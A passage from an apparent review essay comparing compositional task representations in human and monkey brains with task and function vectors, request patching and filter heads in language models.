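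The objection is fair, but these rules have an advantage over the 64 tasks. Each rule pairs a stimulus with a response, and swapping the responses between two rules gives a different compound of the same four elements. If the brain has a distinct pattern for each pairing, the sum of the patterns for house–left and face–right will generally differ from the sum for house–right and face–left. Smolensky's tensor products preserve binding in the same way. However, the experiment doesn't show how the brain represents a single pairing, and an arbitrary pattern for each would explain the decoding equally well.

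Ito and colleagues also studied interacting rules, with a much larger group of 96 people and a set of 64 tasks about coloured bars and tones. In one task, for example, a person presses the left middle finger if both bars are red and the left index finger otherwise. Participants averaged 87.67% accuracy on the four practised tasks and 84.17% on new ones; guessing would give 25%. They did slightly better on new tasks that shared two rules with a practised task (84.86%) than on those that shared one (83.48%). Since participants had practised all 12 rules equally, a purely compositional learner should have done equally well on both kinds. The small difference suggests that people also learned something about particular combinations of rules.

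Ito and colleagues calculated parallelism scores from brain activity during the instruction period, before participants had anything to judge. The score would be 1 if a change of rule always shifted the activity pattern in the same direction. It averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, mainly in higher visual areas and a network that directs attention; 0.22 for logic rules, mainly in frontal and parietal areas; and 0.29 for motor rules, mainly in areas that control movement and register touch. These averages include only regions where the score was statistically significant, so they overstate the typical score across the cortex.

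Measurement noise, by contrast, lowers the scores. Suppose a change of rule produced the same shift in every task, and each measured shift contained independent noise whose squared length was *n* times that of the true shift. The expected score would then be about 1/(1 + *n*), so *n* = 3.5 would reduce a perfect score to 0.22. The scores are therefore good evidence that the brain represents these rules in a form partly shared across tasks, but they can't show whether that form is almost fully shared or only weakly shared.

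Ito and colleagues also trained small artificial networks, with two hidden layers of 128 units, on the same tasks. Without any training, a network got 23% of trials right across the 64 tasks. Pretraining on single rules, such as telling red from blue or pressing with the named finger, raised this only to 32%. Pretraining on tasks that combined two rules raised it to 71%, and using both kinds of pretraining raised it to 92%, still without training on any full task. Pretraining on single rules seems to have helped little when the network had never been trained to combine them. After training on four full tasks as well, networks pretrained on single rules reached 58% on the remaining tasks, and those pretrained on two-rule tasks reached 87%, close to the human figure.

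Parallelism and accuracy on unseen tasks rose together during pretraining, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues take this to mean that the common form directly helped the networks generalise, but the correlation is weak evidence for that, because almost any two measures that improve with training will correlate. Adding single-rule pretraining to two-rule pretraining raised accuracy from 71% to 92% without significantly raising the parallelism score, so something the score does not measure must have improved.

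### Shared subspaces in monkeys

Recordings from individual neurons avoid much of the blurring in fMRI. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (*Nature*, 2025), Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained two monkeys to switch between three tasks. In each task, the monkey saw a coloured shape and reported its category by looking at one of four targets. In the first task, it judged the shape and looked at the upper-left or lower-right target. In the second, it judged the colour and looked at a target on the other diagonal. In the third, it judged the colour, as in the second task, but answered on the same diagonal as in the first.

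The researchers looked for subspaces, or sets of directions in the space of possible neural activity, that carried the same information in more than one task. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained on the second task could decode the colour category in the third task from 65 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. The correct eye movements differed between these tasks, so the classifier was not just decoding the movement. Another classifier, trained on the shape task, could decode the response direction in the third task from 128 milliseconds. The activity thus represented the colour before the response, each in a form also used in another task.

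Red required looking to the lower right in one colour task and to the upper right in the other. A stronger signal in the shared colour subspace predicted a stronger response signal shortly afterwards, but only along the diagonal that the current task required. This comes closer to binding than anything in the human scans, because the same colour representation fed different responses depending on the task. The brain here kept track of which response went with each colour through the route that information took, so a probe that read only the colour would have missed the pairing.

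The monkeys were not instructed, however, and the task changed without a cue once they performed well enough. Each change also switched the diagonal, which the monkeys noticed quickly. But two of the tasks used the first diagonal, so on each return to it they needed dozens of trials to work out from rewards whether to judge shape or colour. They had trained on all three tasks for months before the recordings, so the experiment shows that the brain reuses parts across familiar tasks but doesn't test whether it can assemble a new task from them. Representations of colour generalised less well between tasks in three other brain areas and not at all in the striatum, although representations of response direction generalised everywhere.

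### Evidence for conjunctive codes

Older research on monkeys seems to contradict this. In *The Representation of Multiple Objects in Prefrontal Neuronal Delay Activity*, Warden and Miller (2007) trained two monkeys to remember two objects in sequence and recorded from the same region, the lateral prefrontal cortex. The activity of most neurons depended on the identity of both objects. They add that the activity for a pair was not simply the sum of the activity for each object, because the second object altered the representation of the first. In *Task-Dependent Changes in Short-Term Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*, Warden and Miller (2010) compared recall with recognition and found that most neurons encoded both the task and the objects.

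Cole and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that the monkey prefrontal cortex has a separate code for each combination. The first paper is about remembered objects, so applying it directly to instructed tasks would be hard to justify.

Neurons that respond to combinations are also compatible with a common form at the population level. Tafazoli and colleagues found such neurons in every area they recorded, including the area with the most clearly shared subspaces.

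The human evidence for conjunctive codes comes mainly from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp many times a second. Kikumoto and Mayr (2020), in *Conjunctive Representations that Integrate Stimuli, Responses, and Rules are Critical for Action Selection*, asked people to respond to stimuli according to changing rules. According to Badre's (2024) review, *Cognitive Control*, they could decode the rule, the stimulus and the response separately, and also a signal specific to the combination of all three. The strength of this combined signal was among the best predictors of how quickly a person responded on a given trial. This is a correlation, and close attention on a trial might produce both a stronger signal and a faster response.

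Reaction times also suggest a conjunctive code. Badre reports that people are slower when only one of the rule, stimulus and response changes than when all three do. If people reused separate parts, changing only the rule should be easier than changing everything. A conjunctive code would explain the slowing because the partial match revives the previous combination, which then competes with the new one.

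### Whether both can be true

The two kinds of evidence mostly concern different moments in a task. While a person reads the instruction SWEET–SAME–LEFT INDEX, there is no word to judge and no finger to choose yet, so a code that joins the rule to a particular stimulus and response can't exist until the trial begins. The brain might prepare a task in reusable parts and then form a specific combination to act. Recordings from monkeys fit this idea. Stokes and colleagues found that the prefrontal response to a choice stimulus first reflects the stimulus and then moves towards a state that depends on the current rule. In Bernardi and colleagues' experiment, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex represented context in a common form before the image appeared but not afterwards.

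But the brain does not simply switch from representing a task's parts to representing their combinations. Kikumoto and Mayr found both kinds of signal in the same trials, and the shared subspaces in Tafazoli's monkeys were active while the animals chose their responses. fMRI can't determine the timing in people because blood oxygen changes over several seconds, which blurs together events that EEG can separate.

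*Neural traces of composite tasks in complex task representation* (Lee, Hazeltine and Jiang, 2026) provides more direct evidence about execution. Forty people learned six simple tasks, in each of which they said whether a target had a particular feature. They then learned composite tasks, in which they answered yes if exactly one of two features was present. This exclusive-or rule requires both answers, so the objection to Reverberi's rules does not apply. EEG decoders fitted only on the simple tasks detected the two components of a composite from about 150 milliseconds after the target appeared. The effect was weaker, but still significant, for composites that participants had not practised.

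The decoders also detected a task that participants were not performing. Participants had practised AB and BC, which link A and C through B, before they met AC. While they performed AC, the signal for B reappeared between 850 and 1,000 milliseconds after the target. People with more of this signal in the first block of new composites responded more slowly in that block and the next, but faster in the third. The finding is tentative because it only just reached statistical significance, and the signal was not significantly stronger than in control composites, whose components had no such link. If it holds up, it complicates reading a person's current task from its parts, because a decoder could correctly detect a task that was active in the brain but was not part of the instruction.

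Badre suggests that people rely on reusable parts while a task is new and increasingly on task-specific combinations as practice makes it automatic. That would fit a trade-off he describes, in which shared parts speed up learning but cause interference when two tasks need the same part. Experiments so far only partly support this idea. In Cole's participants, patterns from tasks practised for two hours still carried over to new ones, and the monkeys' subspaces were still shared after months of training. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that the monkeys kept the shared form because they had to keep working out which task applied.

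Cole and colleagues also raise the possibility that the front of the prefrontal cortex holds a task-specific code that coordinates rules that have never been used together. If so, this conjunctive code would bind the reusable parts, and the brain would need both the code and the parts from the moment of instruction.

### What carries over to artificial networks

The brain research suggests the hypothesis that a language model's state while it follows an instruction contains parts that take a common form across tasks, as well as something specific to the combination of those parts. The proportions of the two would vary with the layer and the position in the text. This may not be true, since even small networks that perform the same tasks equally well can organise them differently.

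Neuroscientists trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on 20 standard laboratory tasks at once. In some networks the units formed specialised clusters, each serving a group of related tasks, while in others they hardly clustered at all. The difference depended mostly on the mathematical function that converted a unit's input into its output, a choice unrelated to the tasks.

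Composition also worked for only some tasks within a single network. Each task had its own input signal. One task was to respond in the direction of a stimulus, another was to do so after a delay, and a third was to respond in the opposite direction. Adding the signals for the second and third tasks and subtracting the signal for the first made the network respond in the opposite direction after a delay. The same arithmetic failed for a family of tasks about whether two stimuli matched. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes a similar division in 20 networks trained on five economic tasks. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, but the fifth, which required the network to remember an earlier offer, used a subspace almost at right angles to the others.

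The experimental design carries over to language models more safely than the findings do. A researcher can cross several operations with several arguments, train a probe on a few combinations in which each part appears once, and test it on the rest. It is harder to be sure that a task is new to a language model, since the training text may contain almost any combination, but the researcher can still withhold combinations from the probe. To test binding, the design also needs instructions with two operations and two arguments, which the 64-task experiments never included. In a network, unlike in these human participants, the researcher can follow the probe with an intervention.

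## Whether language models form a representation of the task they are doing

A language model given the text "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" will usually continue with "Cairo". The prompt doesn't tell it to name capitals and its weights haven't changed, so it must get the task from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model might compress the examples into a single internal state that represents the task, and then apply that state to Egypt. Or it might compare Egypt with each example separately and never form such a state, in which case researchers would have no single task representation to examine for parts.

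### Task vectors

Two groups found the first evidence for a single state at about the same time. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models examples of a task followed by a dummy query, such as "plum" after examples that paired foods with colours. They saved the middle-layer activation at the arrow after the dummy query. They then gave the model only the real query, "corn", followed by an arrow, and replaced the activation at that arrow with the saved one, which they called a task vector.

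The vector could not contain the answer, because the model had computed the vector while processing "plum". The later layers could not use the examples, because the new prompt had none. With the vector but no examples, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy across 18 simple tasks. With neither, they reached only 10–20%.

The vector also overrode examples that conflicted with it. In one test, the prompt's examples showed how to pick the last item in a list, but when researchers inserted the vector for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. The later layers therefore relied mostly on the state at the arrow rather than inferring the task again from the examples.

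### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that produce such a state. They searched only the attention heads, since these are what move information between positions. For the capitals task, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, keep those it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head *h* *ā*ₕ.
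2. Scramble the examples, as in "Japan: Santiago, Chile: Paris, France: Tokyo, Egypt:", so that they no longer show which capital belongs to which country.
3. Run the model on the scrambled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record the change in the probability of the right answer:

   effect of *h* = P(Cairo, with *ā*ₕ inserted) − P(Cairo)

4. Repeat this for every head and many prompts, average the effects over all the tasks under study, and keep the heads with the largest averages.
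5. Add up those heads' averages for the capitals task. The sum, *v* = Σ *ā*ₕ, is the function vector.
6. Add *v* to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

If inserting one head's average raises the probability of Cairo from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. Very few heads have a large effect. Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect across tasks and kept the top 10 of 448 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and the top 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Every task's vector therefore comes from the same heads, and only their outputs differ.

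| Model | Scrambled examples | Scrambled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These accuracies are averages over six tasks and cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The prompts without examples are the harder test, because scrambled examples still show that the answer should be a capital. This is probably why the models do fairly well on scrambled examples even without the function vector. When Todd and colleagues instead added a plain average of GPT-J's whole activation, accuracy reached 79.5% with scrambled examples but only 9.5% with none.

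The vector also works in ordinary prose. Adding the antonym vector after "The word 'x', means" raised GPT-J's rate of producing an antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

A function vector triggers a computation in later layers rather than carrying it out itself. The same vector makes the model turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". Adding a fixed vector couldn't do this alone, because if it moved "hot" to "cold", it would move "cold" further in the same direction. The vector also loses most of its effect when researchers add it in late layers, where little computation remains for it to trigger.

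Researchers still disagree about what task vectors are. Hendel and colleagues overwrite a whole activation, while Todd and colleagues add the outputs of selected attention heads, and others have used feed-forward activations or vectors found by optimisation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) calls the question of which activations count as task vectors "still somewhat controversial". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, which would make it more like a single blended example than a statement of the rule.

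### Instructions and demonstrations

People usually tell a model what to do, so a task representation ought to form from an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" as well as from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted Todd's procedure to test this on about 50 tasks in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* A larger model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task. Instructions have no example answers to scramble, so the researchers replaced each instruction with unrelated text of similar length and probability: random tokens, Wikipedia passages, or instructions for other tasks.

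The resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction or examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Actual instructions gave about 83% accuracy in the instruction-tuned 3B Llama model and 85% in the 8B one, so the vectors reproduce much of an instruction's effect but not all of it.

The heads that produced these vectors were mostly not the ones that Todd's original procedure picked out from examples. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, 7 were the same in the 3B models and 4 in the 8B models. This is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 would share an average of 0.6 heads in the 3B models, which have 672 heads, and 0.4 in the 8B models, which have 1,024. The models evidently use some of the same heads for instructions and demonstrations, but a researcher who located the task using examples would miss most of the heads that matter when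 a user gives only an instruction.

Davidson and colleagues then crossed the two methods. Neuroscientists often locate a brain region with one task and record from it during another, and the researchers did the equivalent with heads. They took the heads found with instructions and averaged their outputs on demonstrations, and then did the reverse. Both hybrid vectors worked less well than the ordinary ones, but in most tests the instruction heads lost less accuracy when read during demonstrations than the demonstration heads lost when read during instructions. To explain this, Davidson and colleagues compared the average causal effect of each set of heads under each kind of prompt. The figures for the instruction-tuned 8B model are:

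| Heads found with | Effect with demonstrations | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

The instruction heads affect demonstrations about twice as much (0.0037) as the demonstration heads affect instructions (0.0019). Davidson and colleagues conclude that following instructions draws on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for learning from examples are less useful for instructions. They suggest that learning from examples is the more basic ability, which fits their finding that instruction vectors work better in models trained further after pretraining.

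The table's support for the asymmetry is weaker than it seems, because demonstrations produce larger effects in the top heads generally. When each set of heads is tested on the other kind of prompt, the instruction heads produce 25% of the effect that the best-suited heads produce (0.0037 of 0.0147), and the demonstration heads produce 28% (0.0019 of 0.0067). The demonstration heads lead by more in the other three models. Davidson and colleagues reply that the median head has a larger effect with instructions, but those medians are around a hundred-thousandth or less and are little guide to the top 20. It is safer to conclude that neither set of heads is a good substitute for the other.

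### Heads that name the task

Davidson and colleagues note that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method misses. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a candidate by using the logit lens to translate the output of individual attention heads into words. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an intermediate result to see which tokens score highest. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head's output decodes to "cities" and "towns" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The second prompt contains no word for "city", so the head is not just repeating the text. When the task is to name the company behind a product, the same head's output decodes to "companies".

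On average, 73% of these lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head counted if just one of its ten most favoured tokens matched a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts. The interventions are more persuasive than this overlap. Copying the heads' average outputs into the bare prompt "Japan:" made the model more likely to name the capital, about equally so whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs from prompts about Japan's currency did not have this effect.

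The effect ranged from 10% of the performance on some tasks to 90% on others, so these heads can be only part of the mechanism. Their words can also be vague. For example, "cities" fits both a country's largest city and its capital.

The heads help explain some errors, though. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered with the country, America, instead of the maker, Dodge. Ambiguous examples like the Hwasong-6 missile weakened the heads for naming the maker and strengthened those for naming the country. Yang and colleagues infer that two task representations were competing, which would mean that a model can represent more than one possible task at once.

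### Format in larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) also tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are larger but still well behind today's best models. They extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonym and cause–effect, from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions. In the 70B Llama model, the vectors clustered by type of question rather than by relation.

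This is understandable because the answer to a multiple-choice question is the letter of an option, so the model computes a different output. Also, a function vector is a sum of the average outputs of attention heads, so it includes whatever the prompts have in common, such as their layout.

The researchers also searched for heads that gave similar outputs for any two prompts sharing a relation, regardless of format. They called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In all four models, the five heads that best met this criterion did not overlap with the five that had the largest causal effects. To compare the two kinds of vector, they used a prompt with three antonym pairs, then two translations into French, then the word "salty". Without an added vector, the 70B Llama model's most likely answer was the French translation, with a probability of 49%, while "sweet" had 2%. The table shows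 which token's probability rose most, in percentage points, when they added an antonym vector.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in *sucré*, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The concept vector is closer to what most people mean by a representation of "antonym", because its effect is the same whichever prompts it is extracted from. But it has almost no effect in a prompt without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt has already introduced. They leave open whether the two interact during normal processing or the concept heads are merely a backup.

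Smaller changes of wording reduce accuracy much less. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks in six models with eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Vectors from one template usually worked in the others. In the base 8B Llama model, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points for the strongest tasks and by at most about 18 for any task that worked at all. The answer in every template is a word or short phrase, so the form of the output barely changes. Nadaf also subtracted the average activation on prompts without examples, which should remove some of the effect of layout alone.

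Nadaf's vectors were much less readable than Yang's heads. Even vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of words, so translating an effective vector into words can fail to reveal what it does. In 10 of the 72 pairings of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens could not find the correct answer in any layer of the unsteered model. A more flexible probe found the answer in five of those ten. Both methods tested whether the answer was readable, not the task, so they don't show that the task is unreadable.

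### When the representation is present

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a study from Google DeepMind, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that task representations in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights follow a more complicated pattern than building up as the model reads more examples and then persisting until the work is done. They found largely the same pattern in Qwen3. Every example in their prompts had the same layout, with "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the answer. They copied the activation at each of these markers to the same marker in a prompt without examples and checked whether the model then performed the task. They call a representation that passes this test transferable.

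The activation at the colon just before the answer passed the test. On most tasks, the other markers scored close to zero, however many examples came before them. Yet after one full example, a linear probe on the activation at any of the markers could tell almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. Vocabulary could explain some of this accuracy, since a prompt full of countries is easy to recognise, but the probe remained accurate on nine list tasks that used the same words.

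The model therefore has both a persistent signal of the task's category and a transferable representation that forms just before each answer, disappears, and forms again before the next. The two overlap at the colon before the answer, where a probe trained only at the other markers identified every simple task correctly and was right 75–81% of the time on the list tasks. The category signal is present at that colon in much the same form as at the other markers, along with something else that makes the model act.

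The split has exceptions. Copying the activation from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer partly restored some tasks. In the Qwen models, several other markers could trigger the task if they received the right activation, so those positions can pass on a task even though they don't normally hold it in a usable form.

The representation before the answer accumulates evidence. On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors taken after more examples worked better when transferred. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list. The models got better at both with more examples, but vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires tracking intermediate results, which the model may not condense into one activation.

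A transferable representation can also cover only part of a task. In one task, the input "upper, Greece, artists" requires the output "lower, Athens, artistes", which are an antonym, a capital and a French translation. The vector from the colon made the models produce the antonym but not the rest. When Li and colleagues inserted the same vector at the commas in the output, the models produced the next item correctly less than 1% of the time. Inserting an activation from the matching comma in a prompt with examples raised this to 20–46%, depending on the model, but the models still got the later items wrong.

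The model apparently prepares for each subtask on reaching it. In a normal prompt it can do this by looking back at the examples through the key-value cache, but the test prompt has no examples. The vectors lasted longer in some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list, so the scope of a representation depends on how the task divides into subtasks.

### Longer tasks

A fixed vector has a further limitation when the output depends closely on the details of the input. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derive it from the way attention works. Take one head at one position. Let *u*′ be the output it would have if it could attend only to the query, *w* the share of its attention that stays on the query when examples are present, and *b* what it takes from the examples. Because attention weights add up to one, the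 head's actual output is exactly

*u* = *w u*′ + *b*

If 70% of the attention goes to the examples, *w* is 0.3. The examples then add *b* and scale the query's contribution, *u*′, by 0.3. Adding a fixed vector can reproduce *b*, but it can't shrink *u*′, because *u*′ differs from one query to the next.

Xiong and colleagues therefore average *w* and *b* over a set of queries and apply both to new prompts that have no examples. They do this in every layer, at every position in the query and at every step of the output. On eight tasks, from translating words to mathematics problems, their method did better overall than earlier vector methods. Those methods recovered much of the benefit of examples on simple word tasks but failed on multi-step reasoning.

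The result is evidence against a single location for the task, because the few layers and positions that mattered most differed from task to task. It is less informative about how a model represents a whole reasoning task. A mathematics problem already states what to find, and the prompts without examples also told the model to think step by step, so the method could capture only what the examples added to the problem statement and that instruction.

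Attempts to make one vector guide a long output have had limited success. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) tried four ways of extending its vectors to answers of several tokens, including recomputing the vector before every token, but none worked as well as ordinary examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues had more success controlling a simpler property, the language a program is written in rather than its purpose. Strengthening the heads associated with Python made a model that was writing JavaScript switch to Python 90% of the time, although too much strengthening made it repeat the word "Python".

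### What "the task" refers to

The experiments support a narrower meaning of "task" than the everyday one. Adding a function vector to a suitable activation makes the model carry out a particular mapping from inputs to outputs in a given format. But the same request can have a different function vector when it is posed as an instruction or a multiple-choice question, and the vector may exist only just before the model uses it. The persistent category signal is more like a label for what the prompt contains. Calling either one "the model's task" without saying which would obscure whether the state describes the task or causes the model to perform it.

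These results suggest that an agent told to "archive the draft and delete the report" might not form a usable representation of the deletion until it has finished archiving. A researcher who found no such representation earlier could not conclude that the agent had dropped the second half of the instruction, because the agent could still rebuild the representation from the cached text. This extrapolates from outputs of a few words, as none of these experiments followed an agent through thousands of tokens of work.

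A working function vector also does not show that the model's representation of the task is made of parts. The vector for naming capitals could combine a reusable component for "capital of" with one for countries, or it could be a single pattern unlike that of any other task. Either kind of vector would pass every test described here.

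## Whether the operation and its argument are represented separately

To find out whether a model represents a task in parts, researchers have to change one part inside the model and check that the rest stays the same. If the model represents the operation separately from the file, replacing the component for "archive" with the one for "delete" should turn "archive the report" into "delete the report", and the same replacement should turn "archive the draft" into "delete the draft".

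### Copying a request from one prompt to another

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, ran an early version of this experiment on retrieval tasks, in which a model answers a request from a text. Suppose one prompt tells a story about Christopher in Valencia and asks for the city, while a second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt, saved the residual stream at the last token in one layer, and copied it to the same place in a run on the second prompt. In Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, the answer depended on the layer:

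| Layer of the copy | Answer to the second prompt | What the copy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Nothing |
| 15 to 16 | Paris | The request |
| After 27 | Valencia | The finished answer |

In the middle layers, the model answered the first prompt's request from the second prompt's story as accurately as it normally answers such questions. Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. They tried it on 18 models with up to 70 billion weights and 15 tasks, from translation to understanding code. In 98 of 106 pairings of model and task, the model gave the correct combined answer at least 70% of the probability it normally gave a correct answer. They included only pairings in which the model was already more than 70% accurate, and scored each at its best layer. A suitable layer therefore usually exists, but an overseer would still have to find it.

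Part of this separation is automatic. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so when the story comes before the question, the activations at the story's positions can't reflect the question. The more informative finding is that the last position holds the request for several layers before it holds an answer, in a form that later layers can apply to another story. Copying this state between prompts also worked when the question came before the story in one and after it in the other, so the state doesn't depend on one layout.

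The separation is less clean inside the later layers. Variengien and Winsor found attention heads in Pythia-2.8b that helped retrieve the city only if it had a particular name. One head contributed when the answer was Cusco and did little for other cities. Such a head responds to a combination of one request and one answer, even though the process looks modular from layer to layer. The experiment also copied the request as a single unit, so it separated "find the city" from the story but not "find" from "the city".

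### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a second network to break the model's activations into features, each of which responds to some recognisable property, and traced which features led to the answer. Very similar groups of features were involved in all three languages, so the researchers exchanged one group at a time.

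| Part exchanged | Where its features were active | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last token, middle layers | antonym to synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Argument | The word "small", early layers | "small" to "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | Last token, first few layers | one language to another | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

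The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts and still worked in French and Chinese. This is good evidence that these languages share representations of the operation and the argument. It is weaker evidence that the two are independent of each other, because the researchers changed the language but kept the same pairings of operation and argument. They took the synonym features from a prompt about "small" and tested them on prompts about "small". They took the features for "hot" from a prompt that asked for an opposite and tested them on prompts that asked for an opposite.

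Other work fills some of this gap. Todd and colleagues averaged an antonym vector over many word pairs, and it worked on new words. A forum post, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, finds attention heads in models of various sizes that map "hot" to "cold", "true" to "false" and "north" to "south". The post identifies these heads from their weights, which are the same for every prompt, so the heads can't hold a separate pattern for each request.

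The Haiku experiment has two further weaknesses. First, to change the operation, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their strength in an ordinary synonym prompt, and the output switched only at about four times that strength. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it is therefore uncertain what these features do at normal strength. Second, the antonym features seem to act on the word partly by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, which the researchers' method can't trace, so how the operation is applied to its argument is the step they understand least.

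The shared form isn't complete either. Of 27 features that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. The features for "large" also pushed more directly towards the English word than towards its translations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds that shared circuits form even in models trained without English or any other dominant language. It also changes the output language with a small set of features in the final layers, whereas those in Haiku were in the first few. A detector for one part of a task may therefore have to use different layers in each model.

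### A criterion that works on other lists

A model told to find the fruit in the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" has to apply the criterion "is a fruit" to each item. Programmers call such a yes-or-no criterion a predicate, and the operation that keeps the matching items a filter. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for the predicate in Llama 3.3 70B.

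The researchers found the predicate, such as "is a fruit", in the queries that certain attention heads, called filter heads, compare with the keys at earlier positions. The query encodes what to look for, and each key encodes what kind of thing an item is. To test this, the researchers saved the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and put them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. If the queries carry the predicate, the model should pick the fruit in the new list.

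With 79 heads, under 2% of the total, it did so 86% of the time. The researchers selected those heads by training a mask to produce this effect, then evaluated them on 512 other examples that the model normally got right. The transfer still worked 80% of the time when the original list contained no fruit, so the queries weren't just carrying the name of a fruit from that list.

A similar test supported the other half of the mechanism, the keys. After inserting the query for fruit, the researchers swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, and the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time. It was evidently comparing a portable description of the target with a separate description of each item, which is very close to storing an operation and its argument in separate places.

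The same heads served some predicates much better than others:

| Predicate | Success after transfer |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The researchers had located the heads using only types of object, so the result for professions shows generalisation. The failure on rhymes means that the mechanism covers the meanings of words but not every property by which someone might filter a list. Disabling the heads cut accuracy at picking an item from 100% to 22.5%, but accuracy remained at 90% for counting the matching items and 99% for checking whether there were any. Those tasks also need a predicate, so the model must have another way of applying it.

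The most important limit is that transferring the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list in both prompts. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was checking each item as it processed the list and marking those that matched. They tested this by replacing the activations at every item with activations for the same word from a neutral text, which would erase any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% with the question first but stayed at 96% with the question last. In another experiment, they planted the mark on an item that fitted neither the original question nor the substituted one, and the model chose that item.

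Whether a predicate is available as a separate part can therefore depend on when the model receives it. Users usually instruct an agent before it opens the folder, which corresponds to the question coming first. An agent told to delete all drafts might mark each draft as it reads the list of files, and an overseer who looked only at the newest token could then miss the criterion. However, queries saved from question-first prompts worked 40% of the time in question-last prompts, so the model partly encodes the predicate at the end even when it relies mainly on the marks.

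### Why training might produce separate parts

These experiments find separable parts but don't explain why a network trained only to predict text would form them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose in *Transformers learn factored representations* that such networks have a built-in bias toward forming separable parts. They call this proposal the Factored World Hypothesis.

Suppose several hidden processes jointly produce a text, and a model has to keep track of what state each is in. If a process has three possible states, the model's belief about it consists of three probabilities. They add up to one, so they vary in two dimensions. A model could track each process separately, or it could assign a probability to every combination of states. For *N* processes with *d*₁, …, *d*_N states, the number of dimensions is

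separate tracking: (*d*₁ − 1) + … + (*d*_N − 1)

joint tracking: (*d*₁ × … × *d*_N) − 1

Representing five processes with three states each takes 10 dimensions if they are tracked separately and 242 if they are tracked jointly. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on this case. Each of the 432 tokens stood for a combination of five hidden symbols, and nothing in the data revealed how the tokens were divided. By the end of training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the model's activations, whereas joint tracking would have needed 135. The model in the main experiment had only 120 dimensions, too few to track everything jointly. But a model with 480 dimensions gave similar results, which suggests that a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the separate tracking.

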